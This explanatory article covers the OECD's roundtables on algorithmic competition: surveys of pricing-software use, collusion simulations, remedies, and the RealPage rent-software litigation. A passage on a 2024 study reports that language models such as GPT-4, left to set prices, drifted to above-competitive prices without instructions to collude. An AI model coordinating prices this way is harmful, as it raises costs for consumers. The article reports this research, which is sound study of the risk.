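# The OECD's 2023 Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition

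## The 2017 and 2023 roundtables, and how many firms use pricing algorithms

A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets prices using data on demand, costs, rivals or customers. Airlines, hotels, online shops and petrol stations use such software. Customers can benefit, for instance when a shop cuts a price as soon as demand falls, but competitors can also use it to keep prices up. Large platforms can use other algorithms, such as those that rank search results or allocate orders, to favour their own products. On 14 June 2023 the Competition Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, discussed these harms at a roundtable on "Algorithmic Competition". Its June 2017 roundtable had covered a narrower subject, "Algorithms and Collusion".

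The Committee brings together officials from competition authorities, the agencies that enforce the law against cartels and abuses of market power. A roundtable is one item on its agenda. Beforehand, the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, write a background note, and governments, invited experts and the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents employers, can submit papers. *OECD workshop addresses algorithms collusion issues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) reports nine official papers and three academic ones for the 2017 event. Afterwards, the Secretariat writes a detailed summary of the discussion and a short executive summary.

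None of these documents binds anyone, including the Committee. Delegates at a roundtable exchange views, and only the OECD's governing Council can adopt acts that bind member countries. A background note gives its authors' opinions, and the Secretariat states in a footnote to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) that the text may not reflect the Committee's consensus. The documents are useful as a record of what enforcers had seen and what worried them.

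### From collusion to a wider map of harms

In 2017 the worry was collusion, whether explicit, where competitors communicate and agree not to compete, or tacit, where they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), delegates saw a risk that algorithms would make both easier. A firm that undercuts its fellow colluders profits only until they notice. Software that continuously reads rivals' prices and responds at once shortens that period to almost nothing, so undercutting is no longer profitable. Economists had mostly observed tacit collusion in markets with very few sellers, and the fear was that it would spread to markets with more.

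The 2017 background note described four roles for algorithms in collusion. Monitoring algorithms collect rivals' prices and detect when a firm departs from the collusive price. Parallel algorithms make several sellers' prices move together. Signalling algorithms signal a price rise and check whether rivals follow. One concern in the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) is that software could do this without customers noticing and leaving. Self-learning algorithms, instructed only to maximise profit, might discover by trial and error that high prices are profitable as long as rivals keep theirs high too. The 2017 discussion mentioned other harms only briefly, such as rankings that exclude a competitor, and advised authorities to change policy slowly because so little was known.

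By 2023 authorities had dealt with algorithms in cases that didn't involve collusion. The OECD's background note, *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), by Antonio Capobianco and Daniel Westrik of its Competition Division, therefore covered the subject more broadly. Frédéric Jenny chaired the discussion. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) lists among the experts Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa; Emilio Calvano, a professor at the University of Rome who had helped run the best-known simulations of colluding algorithms; and Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms.

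Capobianco and Westrik start from three routes to collusion:

- Competitors make an explicit agreement and let software carry it out. The software detects a firm that deviates and responds, which makes the agreement more stable.
- Competitors (the spokes) take their prices from the same software supplier (the hub) and may exchange information through it. This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement.
- Self-learning algorithms settle on high prices by themselves, with no exchange of information between the firms.

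The rest of the map covers conduct by dominant firms, which have enough market power that competition law imposes special duties on them. Their conduct is exclusionary if it harms consumers indirectly, by shutting out rivals. Exclusionary conduct includes self-preferencing, where a firm's ranking or allocation favours its own or affiliated products over those of rivals. It also includes three older practices that software can make cheaper: predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive a rival out), loyalty rebates, and the tying or bundling of products.

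Algorithmic targeting makes below-cost pricing cheaper for a dominant firm by letting it charge one price to customers likely to switch to a rival and another to those likely to stay. Suppose the firm has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 might leave for a newcomer. If it charges a single price, it has to sell below cost to all 1,000 to keep those 100. Targeting lets it sell below cost only to the 100 and charge the other 900 the same price as before. The firm needs to know only which group each customer falls into, not their exact willingness to pay, so targeting is much less technically demanding than fully personalised pricing.

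Exploitative conduct harms customers directly, through excessive prices, unfair terms or price discrimination. Excessive advertising or data collection can also count as an excessive price. Authorities rarely pursue such conduct, whether or not it involves algorithms. The competition rules of the United States, Canada and Mexico do not cover it, and elsewhere an authority has to show what a fair price would have been.

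There were few algorithm cases up to 2023, and most concerned self-preferencing. The Secretariat knew of no case of autonomous tacit collusion, or of algorithmic predation, rebates or tying. Even so, Capobianco and Westrik judged that the biggest threat from collusion lay in third-party pricing software, which an outside supplier provides to several firms. They pointed to research on German petrol stations and to American lawsuits over hotel rooms and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

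### Why the law reaches agreements but usually not tacit collusion

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree on a high price, but not to charge the same high price independently. In the European Union, the rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an infringement requires some communication and a sense of mutual commitment, a "meeting of minds". A firm may adapt to what its competitors do, or to what it expects them to do, provided that it decides for itself. One reason for allowing this is that a ban would be impractical. Two petrol stations on the same road can read each other's signs, and each may see that a price cut would only start a price war. To stop them from acting on that knowledge, a court would have to order each owner to set prices as if the other's sign were not there.

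When people agree to fix prices, the analysis is the same whether or not they use software to carry out the agreement. The standard examples are two cases involving poster sellers on Amazon, one in the US and one in the UK. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, an e-commerce executive. He and other sellers had fixed prices and written code that made their pricing software follow the agreement. A year later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that two poster sellers, Trod and GB Eye, had agreed not to undercut each other. Sellers on Amazon commonly use repricing software with a rule such as "stay a certain percentage below competing offers", and two sellers with that rule push each other's prices down. The OECD background note explains that the software also has a list of competitors to ignore, and that Trod and GB Eye each put the other on it. GB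 Eye then applied to the CMA for leniency and admitted the agreement, so the authority could establish an ordinary cartel without working out how a complicated algorithm reached its decisions.

Competition law is harder to apply to self-learning algorithms that collude without such an agreement. At the 2023 roundtable, the EU's delegation held that firms should be responsible for collusion they benefit from but conceded, according to the OECD summary of discussion, that finding a meeting of minds between two programs would be difficult. Gal thought existing tools might suffice where algorithms facilitate an agreement, but that authorities lacked appropriate tools for autonomous coordination. Respondents to a 2021 CMA consultation had drawn the same distinction, saying that existing law already covered most harms, with autonomous tacit collusion the main exception.

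Lawyers have proposed several fixes. One would redefine "agreement" so that it no longer depends on communication. Another would make firms liable for practices that ease coordination, such as telling competitors which data or decision rules their algorithms use. This would also catch some useful conduct, since such information can help buyers and new entrants. The EU delegation floated *culpa in vigilando*, fault through poor supervision, under which a company is responsible for what its algorithm does. Calvano liked the idea but thought that companies would find it very hard to foresee the effects of their algorithms. Others doubt that the gap matters until someone shows that autonomous collusion happens at scale, which seems reasonable given the absence of cases. The question was still open in June 2026, when a Competition Law Association panel that included a CMA official discussed whether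 Article 101 is flexible enough (*When Codes Collude*, 2026).

### What the OECD did next

Jenny closed the 2023 discussion by proposing a roundtable on AI, data and competition. In 2024 the Secretariat produced a background note with almost the same title. The Committee discussed cloud computing in June 2025, according to a later OECD paper. Jackson and Hogg of the Competition Division wrote a note on AI infrastructure for its December 2025 session. This work followed up a warning by France's delegate in 2023 that few companies could afford to train large language models and that most of them already held strong positions in other digital markets.

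The OECD returned to pricing algorithms in 2025, when Canada, then holding the G7 presidency, asked it for a note on the subject. The OECD found that authorities in the G7 countries had responded mostly with studies and consultations. The few cases rested on traditional theories such as price-fixing, information exchange and hub-and-spoke arrangements. The OECD again considered collusion the most significant concern. This looks like a step back from the wider range of concerns in 2023, but the note was limited to pricing algorithms, which excluded most cases about ranking. In the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), Ania Thiemann added a newer problem, AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision and make it harder to say who is liable.

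### How many firms use pricing algorithms

Collusion between algorithms is a remote problem if few firms let software set their prices. Capobianco and Westrik collected the available surveys in an annex to the OECD background note. Six of them collected answers directly from firms. An academic researcher surveyed 111 firms in Singapore and found that 8 of the 64 engaged in e-commerce used algorithmic pricing. European competition authorities carried out the other five surveys.

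| Survey | Sample | Attention to rivals' prices | Use of pricing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1,051 retailers, nearly all selling online | 49% tracked them, two thirds of those with software | about 11% |
| Netherlands | 2,125 firms across the economy | 36% used them to set their own prices | 6% |
| Denmark | 106 e-commerce companies | no figure | 17% |
| Norway | 51 firms in various sectors | 55% used monitoring algorithms | 20% |
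| Portugal | 38 firms with an online presence | 47% tracked them, 78% of those with software | 7.9% |

Firms in these samples commonly use software to monitor rivals, but few let it set their prices. About a quarter of the EU retailers used monitoring software and changed their prices in response, but most of them made the changes by hand. The 17% in Denmark is about 18 companies, and only around six of those had an algorithm that controlled prices directly.

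The percentages don't support many conclusions beyond that. Portugal's 7.9% is three of 38 firms. Even if the 38 had been a random draw from the economy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 21%, overlapping with Norway's, which runs from about 11% to 32%. The authorities also counted different things. The Danish figure includes software that just supplies information for a pricing decision, while the Portuguese figure covers only software that sets prices automatically. The surveys don't establish a trend either. At the roundtable, the Portuguese delegate cited a 2021 survey in which 21% of respondents systematically monitored competitors' prices, less than half the 2019 share. But that survey covered electronic products and online retail, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that any firm had stopped monitoring prices.

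The surveys have a more serious omission for hub-and-spoke arrangements. An authority would need to know which competitors in a market buy from the same supplier, and a national percentage doesn't show this. In Denmark, 80% of users had built their algorithm in-house. Portugal tried to approach outside developers, found that most were abroad, and suggested that authorities map them jointly. The surveys also leave out the ranking and allocation algorithms behind most of the actual cases.

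Personalised prices, which depend on what the seller knows about the customer, are harder to survey because customers dislike them and firms have reason not to disclose them. The European Commission therefore sent mystery shoppers to 160 websites in eight countries. It recorded personalised prices in 6% of its tests, with a median price difference below 1.6%, whereas 61% of the websites personalised the order in which they showed offers. The UK authorities looked for personalised pricing in 2012 and 2017 and found none. Such tests don't depend on firms disclosing their practices, but they can miss personalised prices if the invented shoppers lack the traits a firm uses to set them.

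All of this fieldwork dates from 2021 or earlier. In the largest recent survey, the Bank of England asked more than 1,600 UK firms in its Decision Maker Panel about their pricing methods in the three months to January 2026 (Bank of England, *This time it's personal*). Some 21% already used prices that respond to market conditions (Crowdfund Insider, *Bank of England Examines How Global Financial and Lending Strategies Impact UK*, 2026), and a third planned to (Asian Trader, *Surge pricing could be coming to supermarkets, Bank of England warns*). The gap between this 21% and the Dutch 6% may not reflect growth, because the country, the sectors and the question all differ. The Bank surveys a standing panel, so it can repeat the question and measure the trend, which the older surveys don't show.

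Other researchers no longer rely on what firms tell them. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, counted job advertisements that mention AI pricing and found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt it. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to hand over documents on personalised pricing. The Italian competition authority simulated different customers on airline websites for a study of flights to Sicily and Sardinia. Its preliminary 2024 report, described in the OECD note for the G7, found that personalised fares were still rare and that most price differences came from the time of booking and the state of demand, although some airlines were testing how passengers react to price. The Bank of England economists Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026) write in *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* that it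 is still unclear how finely firms target individual demand.

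## Theory, simulations and market data on algorithmic harm

The OECD background note's evidence on how pricing software affects prices consists of simulations, economic models and one large study of petrol stations. In 2023, this evidence gave good reason to think that software could raise prices without any agreement between firms, but it showed little about how often this happens. Surveys measure how many firms use the software, but not its effect on prices.

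### How a program can learn to keep prices high

Most of the simulations used Q-learning, a method by which a program finds out through trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program revises a single cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

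new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight on new experience, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95 and the cell's value is 10. The program earns 2 and reaches a situation whose best cell is 12. The new experience is worth 2 + 0.95 × 12 = 13.4, so the cell moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 10.34. Because the update includes the value of the next situation, a price cut that pays well today but starts a price war tomorrow can end up with a low value. The program also has to try prices that look bad, so it chooses at random at first and less often over time.

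Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete in a simulated market. The firms sold similar but not identical products, each with a unit cost of 1, and chose from 15 prices in each round. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells to fill. Neither program had instructions to cooperate or any way to communicate. The competitive price in this market was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

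To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index runs from 0% for full competition to 100% for perfect collusion. It ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random choice declines. In the main experiment of 1,000 runs it averaged 85%, equivalent to profits about 44% above the competitive level. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

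High prices alone don't establish collusion, because a badly trained program may fail to find a profitable price cut. So Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, ended up charging close to the competitive price. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit.

They also tested directly whether the programs punished price cuts. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs continue as they had learned. The rival cut its price too, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and a cut from 1.78 reduced the program's discounted profit by 3–4%. After a small forced cut, both programs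 priced below it in the next round before raising their prices again, which is hard to explain as a simple return to the earlier prices.

### Whether the programs really collude

The obvious weakness is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes per round. Prices did start to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But most of what a program learned applied only to the partner it had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

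Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) raised more basic objections in *Artificial Collusion*. They studied the same algorithm with only two possible prices, which let them identify the pairs of strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts. The programs often failed to reach such pairs, or reached them very slowly, and many runs ended at high prices without one. Strategies that weren't collusive could also produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut, so the pattern doesn't prove punishment.

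They also argued for judging an algorithm by the firm's total discounted profit, which is what the firm is trying to maximise. The index measures profit only after learning has ended. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 200 rounds ahead is worth less than a ten-thousandth of profit today, so a firm that discounts at that rate would hardly wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for learning to end.

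Slightly better software may not collude at all. Den Boer and colleagues cited work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose programs also took into account what other prices would have earned in the same round. These programs learned faster and arrived at competitive prices. Den Boer and colleagues did not consider Q-learning an effective colluding algorithm, but they thought someone could certainly build one with more advanced methods.

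### Fast responses can raise prices without collusion

Pricing software can weaken competition without learning anything, simply by matching a rival's price cuts. Suppose two shops have a unit cost of 10 and each sells 50 units at 15, for a profit of 250. If one cuts its price to 13 and wins all 100 customers before the other reacts, it earns 300. But if the other shop's software matches the cut at once, no customers switch and the first shop earns only 150, so it leaves its price at 15.

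The OECD background note explains that pricing algorithms can make prices across a market higher than they would otherwise be, even though nobody colludes. Brown and MacKay analysed this effect in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Den Boer and colleagues' objection about learning time does not apply here, because a simple matching rule is enough to produce the effect. Such rules are far more common than self-learning software, so this may well be the more important mechanism in practice.

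The background note concluded in 2023 that the feasibility and scale of autonomous collusion were still unclear. Some scholars it cites considered the risk overstated, while others thought the lack of cases was misleading. Calvano told the roundtable that a pricing program can also fail at its task and set prices too high, which costs customers as much as collusion would.

### Language models and the debate since 2023

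Large language models weaken the objection about time because they don't have to learn from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. The models received past prices and profits and wrote notes to themselves between rounds. Within a few hundred rounds, they reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The models' written plans mentioned the danger of a price war.

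These markets are simulated, and GPT-4 is much weaker than the models available in late 2026. But a firm that uses a language model this way would not have to wait years for high prices, and it might raise prices by accident through an instruction that looks harmless.

The case against relying on Q-learning simulations has since become stronger. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026 adds that the simulated firms all commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested performs better. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software so closely. The paper leaves open whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat, but argues that authorities have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing software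 unless firms use it to carry out a cartel or write it with collusive intent.

That conclusion is convincing for Q-learning, but it may not hold for language models, because two firms could easily buy the same model without coordinating, and neither would have to train it from scratch.

### Prices at German petrol stations

The strongest market evidence in 2023 came from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) uses minute-by-minute prices for all 16,027 German stations from 2014 through 2019. It defines local markets in two ways, by a one-kilometre radius around a station and by postcode.

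The researchers had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred its use from how stations set prices. Software changes prices more often and by different amounts, and it responds to rivals more quickly. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures jumped at about the same time. This method can misclassify a station that changed its pricing for some other reason.

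According to the OECD background note, which used the 2020 working paper, margins rose by 28% in local duopolies where both stations adopted the software but did not change in local monopolies. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without a local rival should have benefited too.

The 28% is an increase in the station's margin, not in the pump price. A station that earns 8 cents a litre would earn about 2 cents more, which is a small part of what a driver pays but a large gain for the station.

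Assad and colleagues considered two explanations. The programs might have failed to learn how to compete, for example by not giving the best response to a rival's price, or they might have learned to collude tacitly. The researchers favoured tacit collusion, but prices alone can't rule out the first explanation or the fast matching that Brown and MacKay describe.

The background note also cites this study to support its judgement that the biggest threat comes from competitors who use the same supplier's software. The data are weaker on that point because the researchers had to infer whether a station used software at all, so they couldn't observe whether two neighbours had bought it from the same company.

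### Targeted price cuts against a rival

Courts have generally treated predatory pricing as rare because it's expensive. The background note relies on Cheng and Nowag (2022), who argue that it becomes less expensive when a firm can target its price cuts at the customers most likely to leave. Suppose a dominant firm has 100 customers and a unit cost of 10, and normally charges 15. 20 of those customers are likely to switch to a new rival unless the firm offers them a price of 8.

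| Response | Profit from the 20 | Profit from the other 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the 20 leave | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Charge everyone 8 | −40 | −160 | −200 |
| Charge only the 20 a price of 8 | −40 | 400 | 360 |

Compared with letting the 20 customers go, cutting the price for everyone costs the firm 600, while a targeted cut costs 40. In the United States, a predation case must also address recoupment, the later period when the firm raises prices to recover its losses. European law doesn't require proof of this. A firm that targets its price cut has little to recover. One round of sales to the same 20 customers at 15 would bring in 100.

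Targeting also complicates the usual test for predation, which compares price with cost. The average price in the example is 13.60, well above the cost of 10, so a test based on the average would clear the firm. Cheng and Nowag would compare price and cost only for the sales that the rival could win, where the price is 8 and the cost is 10.

A second standard test is whether a rival as efficient as the dominant firm could survive. A newcomer may produce just as cheaply but lack the data to tell which customers might switch. It isn't clear whether the law should treat that newcomer as equally efficient.

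A firm could similarly offer rebates mainly to customers who might leave. It could also tie two products, selling loyal customers only the bundle and using the profit to discount the bundle for everyone else.

All this is still theory, as the Secretariat knew of no predation, rebate or tying case of this kind. The nearest example at the roundtable came from Gal, who said, according to the OECD summary of discussion, that Uber had developed an algorithm to find drivers likely to also work for its competitor Lyft, and sent them targeted offers. The theory also depends on how well the firm can identify customers at risk of leaving. If the software in the example wrongly gave the discount to 20 loyal customers too, profit would fall from 360 to 220, and the firm would do better to let the at-risk customers leave.

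### Remedies for tacit collusion

Since the law usually permits tacit collusion, most proposed remedies are meant to change the market or the software. Gal (2022) made two of the more radical proposals in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*.

One is to freeze the price of the cheapest supplier for a period. In the earlier two-shop example, if the regulator freezes one shop's price at 15, the other can charge 14, win all 100 customers and earn 400 instead of 250, because the first shop can't match the cut. The freeze removes the fast response that keeps prices high. But if firms know that the cheapest supplier will be frozen, each has a reason not to be the cheapest. The frozen firm also can't adjust its price when its costs change.

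The other proposal is a disruptive algorithm. A regulator would subsidise one supplier to charge lower, possibly competitive prices, which would make the market harder for the other programs to predict. The simulations give this some support. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra firm enter and leave at random, the profit index fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable. Prices stayed well above the competitive level, although a subsidised discounter might have a larger effect than a firm that comes and goes. The regulator would have to pay for the scheme and work out what a competitive price is.

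In 2023, Norway's delegate proposed a simpler measure, limiting how often firms may change prices. Australia's delegate replied that Perth had tried this for petrol, and that price cycles had become longer and prices had risen above those in regions without the rule. This is one delegate's brief account, and Perth may differ from other regions in other ways. The example counts more against a general limit on price changes than against Gal's freeze, which would bind one supplier and leave its competitors free to undercut it.

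The Australian delegate also suggested giving consumers access to the data that firms use to set prices. But *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination* (Gal, 2017) described apps for finding cheap petrol that had pushed prices up, because stations could see one another's price changes in real time.

Regulators could instead restrict the software. A court can order a firm to use a program that doesn't store rivals' prices, though it can't make a shop owner forget them. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that courts could tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices. Calvano's programs without memory show that such a restriction can work, at least in a simulation. However, a shop that can't see its rivals' prices also can't deliberately undercut them.

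Such a rule also has to tell firms exactly what they may not do. In the published version of her article, Gal (2023) points out that it is hard to separate the parts of a program that lead to coordination from the rest. Den Boer and colleagues' work makes this harder. If a forced price cut can produce the same pattern with and without collusion, a regulator can't use that test alone to decide which programs to ban.

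The EU delegate's idea of holding firms liable for failing to supervise an algorithm would leave the choice of software to them. It would work best where a firm can test for the problem in advance, for instance by trying several versions of a language model's instructions. Such tests may reveal little about programs that keep learning, because Calvano's programs behaved very differently with a new partner. A firm could watch its margins instead, but high margins can also come from a good product or low costs. A court would need to decide how much testing is enough, and the delegate didn't propose a standard.

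Buyers might also solve part of the problem themselves. In her 2017 paper, Gal suggested that software could pool many customers' orders into a few large ones, giving each seller a stronger reason to undercut a collusive price. It could also refuse to buy above a certain price, or always place some orders with a new supplier. Regulators would not have to prove collusion or inspect any code. But buying groups can raise competition law concerns of their own, and Gal expected the large platforms to compete to provide this software, which might then serve sellers' interests instead of buyers'.

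## Competition cases on shared pricing software and self-preferencing

Capobianco and Westrik thought in 2023 that the biggest threat of collusion came from competitors using the same supplier's pricing software. The largest such case, against the American company RealPage, has since revealed a lot about how this software can work, but it has mostly produced settlements, which don't establish whether anyone broke the law.

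### How a software supplier can become a hub

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors don't have to contact each other because each deals only with the supplier. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. Landlord A has ten empty flats and is thinking of cutting the rent from $1,500 to $1,450, since renters might go to landlord B instead. If A knew that B was full, it would have less reason to cut. B would not normally tell A this. But if both give their occupancy figures to one supplier whose software uses B's figures to price A's flats, the software can recommend that A stay at $1,500. A never sees B's figures and may not even know that B is a customer.

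Firms that use the same software can also move their prices together without exchanging data, because the software may react to the same news in the same way. This is harder to treat as an infringement because firms often react alike without software.

Earlier hub-and-spoke cases could rely on an explicit message. In the European case *Eturas*, which the OECD background note cites, an online travel platform emailed travel agents to say it was capping discounts. Pricing software may send its customers only a price, so a case depends largely on what each customer agreed to when it signed up and whose data the software used to recommend the price.

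### What RealPage's software did with landlords' data

RealPage, based in Texas, is the largest US supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. In May 2023, Capobianco and Westrik could report only that renters had sued, alleging that RealPage's YieldStar program might help landlords coordinate. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024 and added six property management companies to the suit in January 2025.

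The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) gives the most detailed account of RealPage's software, although the company settled before that account could be tested at trial. YieldStar and a newer program, AI Revenue Management, drew rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the software that landlords use for everyday administration, such as collecting rent. A third program, Lease Rent Options, relied on figures that landlords entered themselves, which had sometimes included confidential information.

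RealPage used the landlords' data at two stages. It first trained models on the data, for instance to predict how likely a tenant was to renew a lease. Then, when a landlord asked for a price, the software used competitors' confidential data again, including to set a floor and a ceiling for the recommended price.

The department objected to these limits because, it alleged, the software never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. If the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,600, and the software calculates a rent of $1,350 in one month and $1,650 in another, it recommends $1,400 and $1,650. The recommended rents average $1,525, although the calculated rents average $1,500. A separate rule raised the recommended rent once a type of flat had reached its target occupancy.

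The department also alleged that competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies at user meetings organised by RealPage.

The legal case against RealPage did not depend on an agreement between programs, because every landlord had signed a licence with the company. The department alleged that the landlords had agreed to share confidential data and to align their prices by using the software as RealPage designed it. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that other suppliers could compete only by making similar data agreements. The OECD background note treats collusion and exclusion as separate harms, but in this case the same pool of data could cause both.

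RealPage asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues publicly that landlords make their own decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that landlords don't have to follow the software's recommendations, and the company's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said that RealPage helps them make "informed, independent decisions" (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). Independent decisions would be lawful, but a recommendation can influence a landlord who doesn't follow it exactly. If the software suggests $1,550 and the landlord settles on $1,530, the rent may still be higher than it would have been without the suggestion.

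### The settlement with the Justice Department

RealPage and the department filed their settlement on 24 November 2025. The software may now use the property owner's own data and public data to recommend a rent, but not competitors' confidential data, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, the software can use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

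The rules for training are looser. RealPage can train its models on confidential data from many landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. Only about 7% of US leases run longer than 12 months, so the settlement treats lease data as safe once they are 16 months old. With one exception, RealPage can't train on the rents themselves. The settlement lets existing models distinguish between states but not cities, and bars new ones from distinguishing between parts of the country at all. The department reasoned that landlords compete in local markets, which tend to be smaller than a state.

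RealPage also has to change the limits on recommendations. If the software can go 5% above the ceiling, it must be able to go 5% below the floor, and the landlord has to choose the percentage. In the earlier example this would permit both $1,350 and $1,650. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make them hard to reject.

A monitor paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. Officials can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing.

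The department settled to avoid what it called the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. According to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026), a group that favours stronger enforcement criticised the result, and the department replied that the settlement fully resolved its concerns. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin concluded in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that landlords could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

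The RealPage settlement should largely stop landlords' current confidential data from influencing their competitors' rents. It does much less to stop competitors from pricing with the same models. Two landlords on the same street can still use software that RealPage trained on the same older data and that can respond to the rents their rivals advertise. If Brown and MacKay are right that fast responses to visible prices weaken competition, some of the harm could continue without any confidential data.

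A federal judge in North Carolina approved the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May, and Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) confirmed it a day later. The settlement doesn't include the states, despite MLex's headline. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte broadcaster, reported that only the department and RealPage were parties, and the North Carolina attorney general's office told the station that the state's own case was continuing.

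### Settlements with landlords, renters and states

The Justice Department has also negotiated settlements with landlords. Its case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, lists settlements with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor. Willow Bridge settled in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September.

Property managers also pose a hub-and-spoke problem, because they often run buildings for competing owners. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle therefore can't use third-party software that pools data from buildings with different owners.

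Some of the landlords' terms may favour RealPage in a market the Justice Department had accused it of monopolising. Under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, the landlord can use RealPage's software without further proof once the court has approved RealPage's own settlement. Any other outside supplier has to certify that its product complies, although only RealPage has a monitor. The proposed judgment also states that information doesn't become confidential just because a third party sells it by subscription, so data vendors may still be able to tell landlords a good deal about each other.

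Nine states reached separate agreements with Greystar and LivCor for $7 million each. Courthouse News reported the Greystar deal. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) states that the LivCor payment "is not a penalty".

Renters obtained far more through their own lawsuits, filed from late 2022. About 40 property companies agreed to pay $359.925 million, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented in buildings with a licence for RealPage's software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim.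 RealPage is not on the website's list of settling companies.

RealPage argues that its settlement with the federal government leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia has its own lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords, and has settled with two of the landlords for $9.3 million (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). The judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial on the rest of the case (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

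None of these settlements establishes whether the software raised rents or anyone colluded. The companies denied wrongdoing. A company may settle because a trial would cost too much, even if it expects to win, and renters may accept less than they think they lost. The Justice Department's settlement also does not count as proof in private lawsuits against RealPage.

The $360 million is therefore a poor measure of how much rents went up. To estimate the increase, an economist would have to compare similar buildings with and without the software, as the German petrol study did for stations, and separate the effect of coordination from that of better forecasting.

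The settlements don't set rules for other software suppliers either. That would take a court precedent or legislation.

### Las Vegas hotels, French car parts and Spanish estate agents

The OECD background note discusses a case against Las Vegas hotels at greater length than RealPage. In January 2023 customers sued the operators of several hotels on the Strip, including Caesars, MGM, Wynn and Treasure Island, over three programs supplied by the Rainmaker Group. GuestRev recommends room prices, RevCaster collects competitors' prices, and GroupRev forecasts demand from groups such as conference visitors. The customers alleged that the hotels had replaced their independent decisions with shared algorithms. Rainmaker had advertised that its clients accepted 90% of GuestRev's recommendations.

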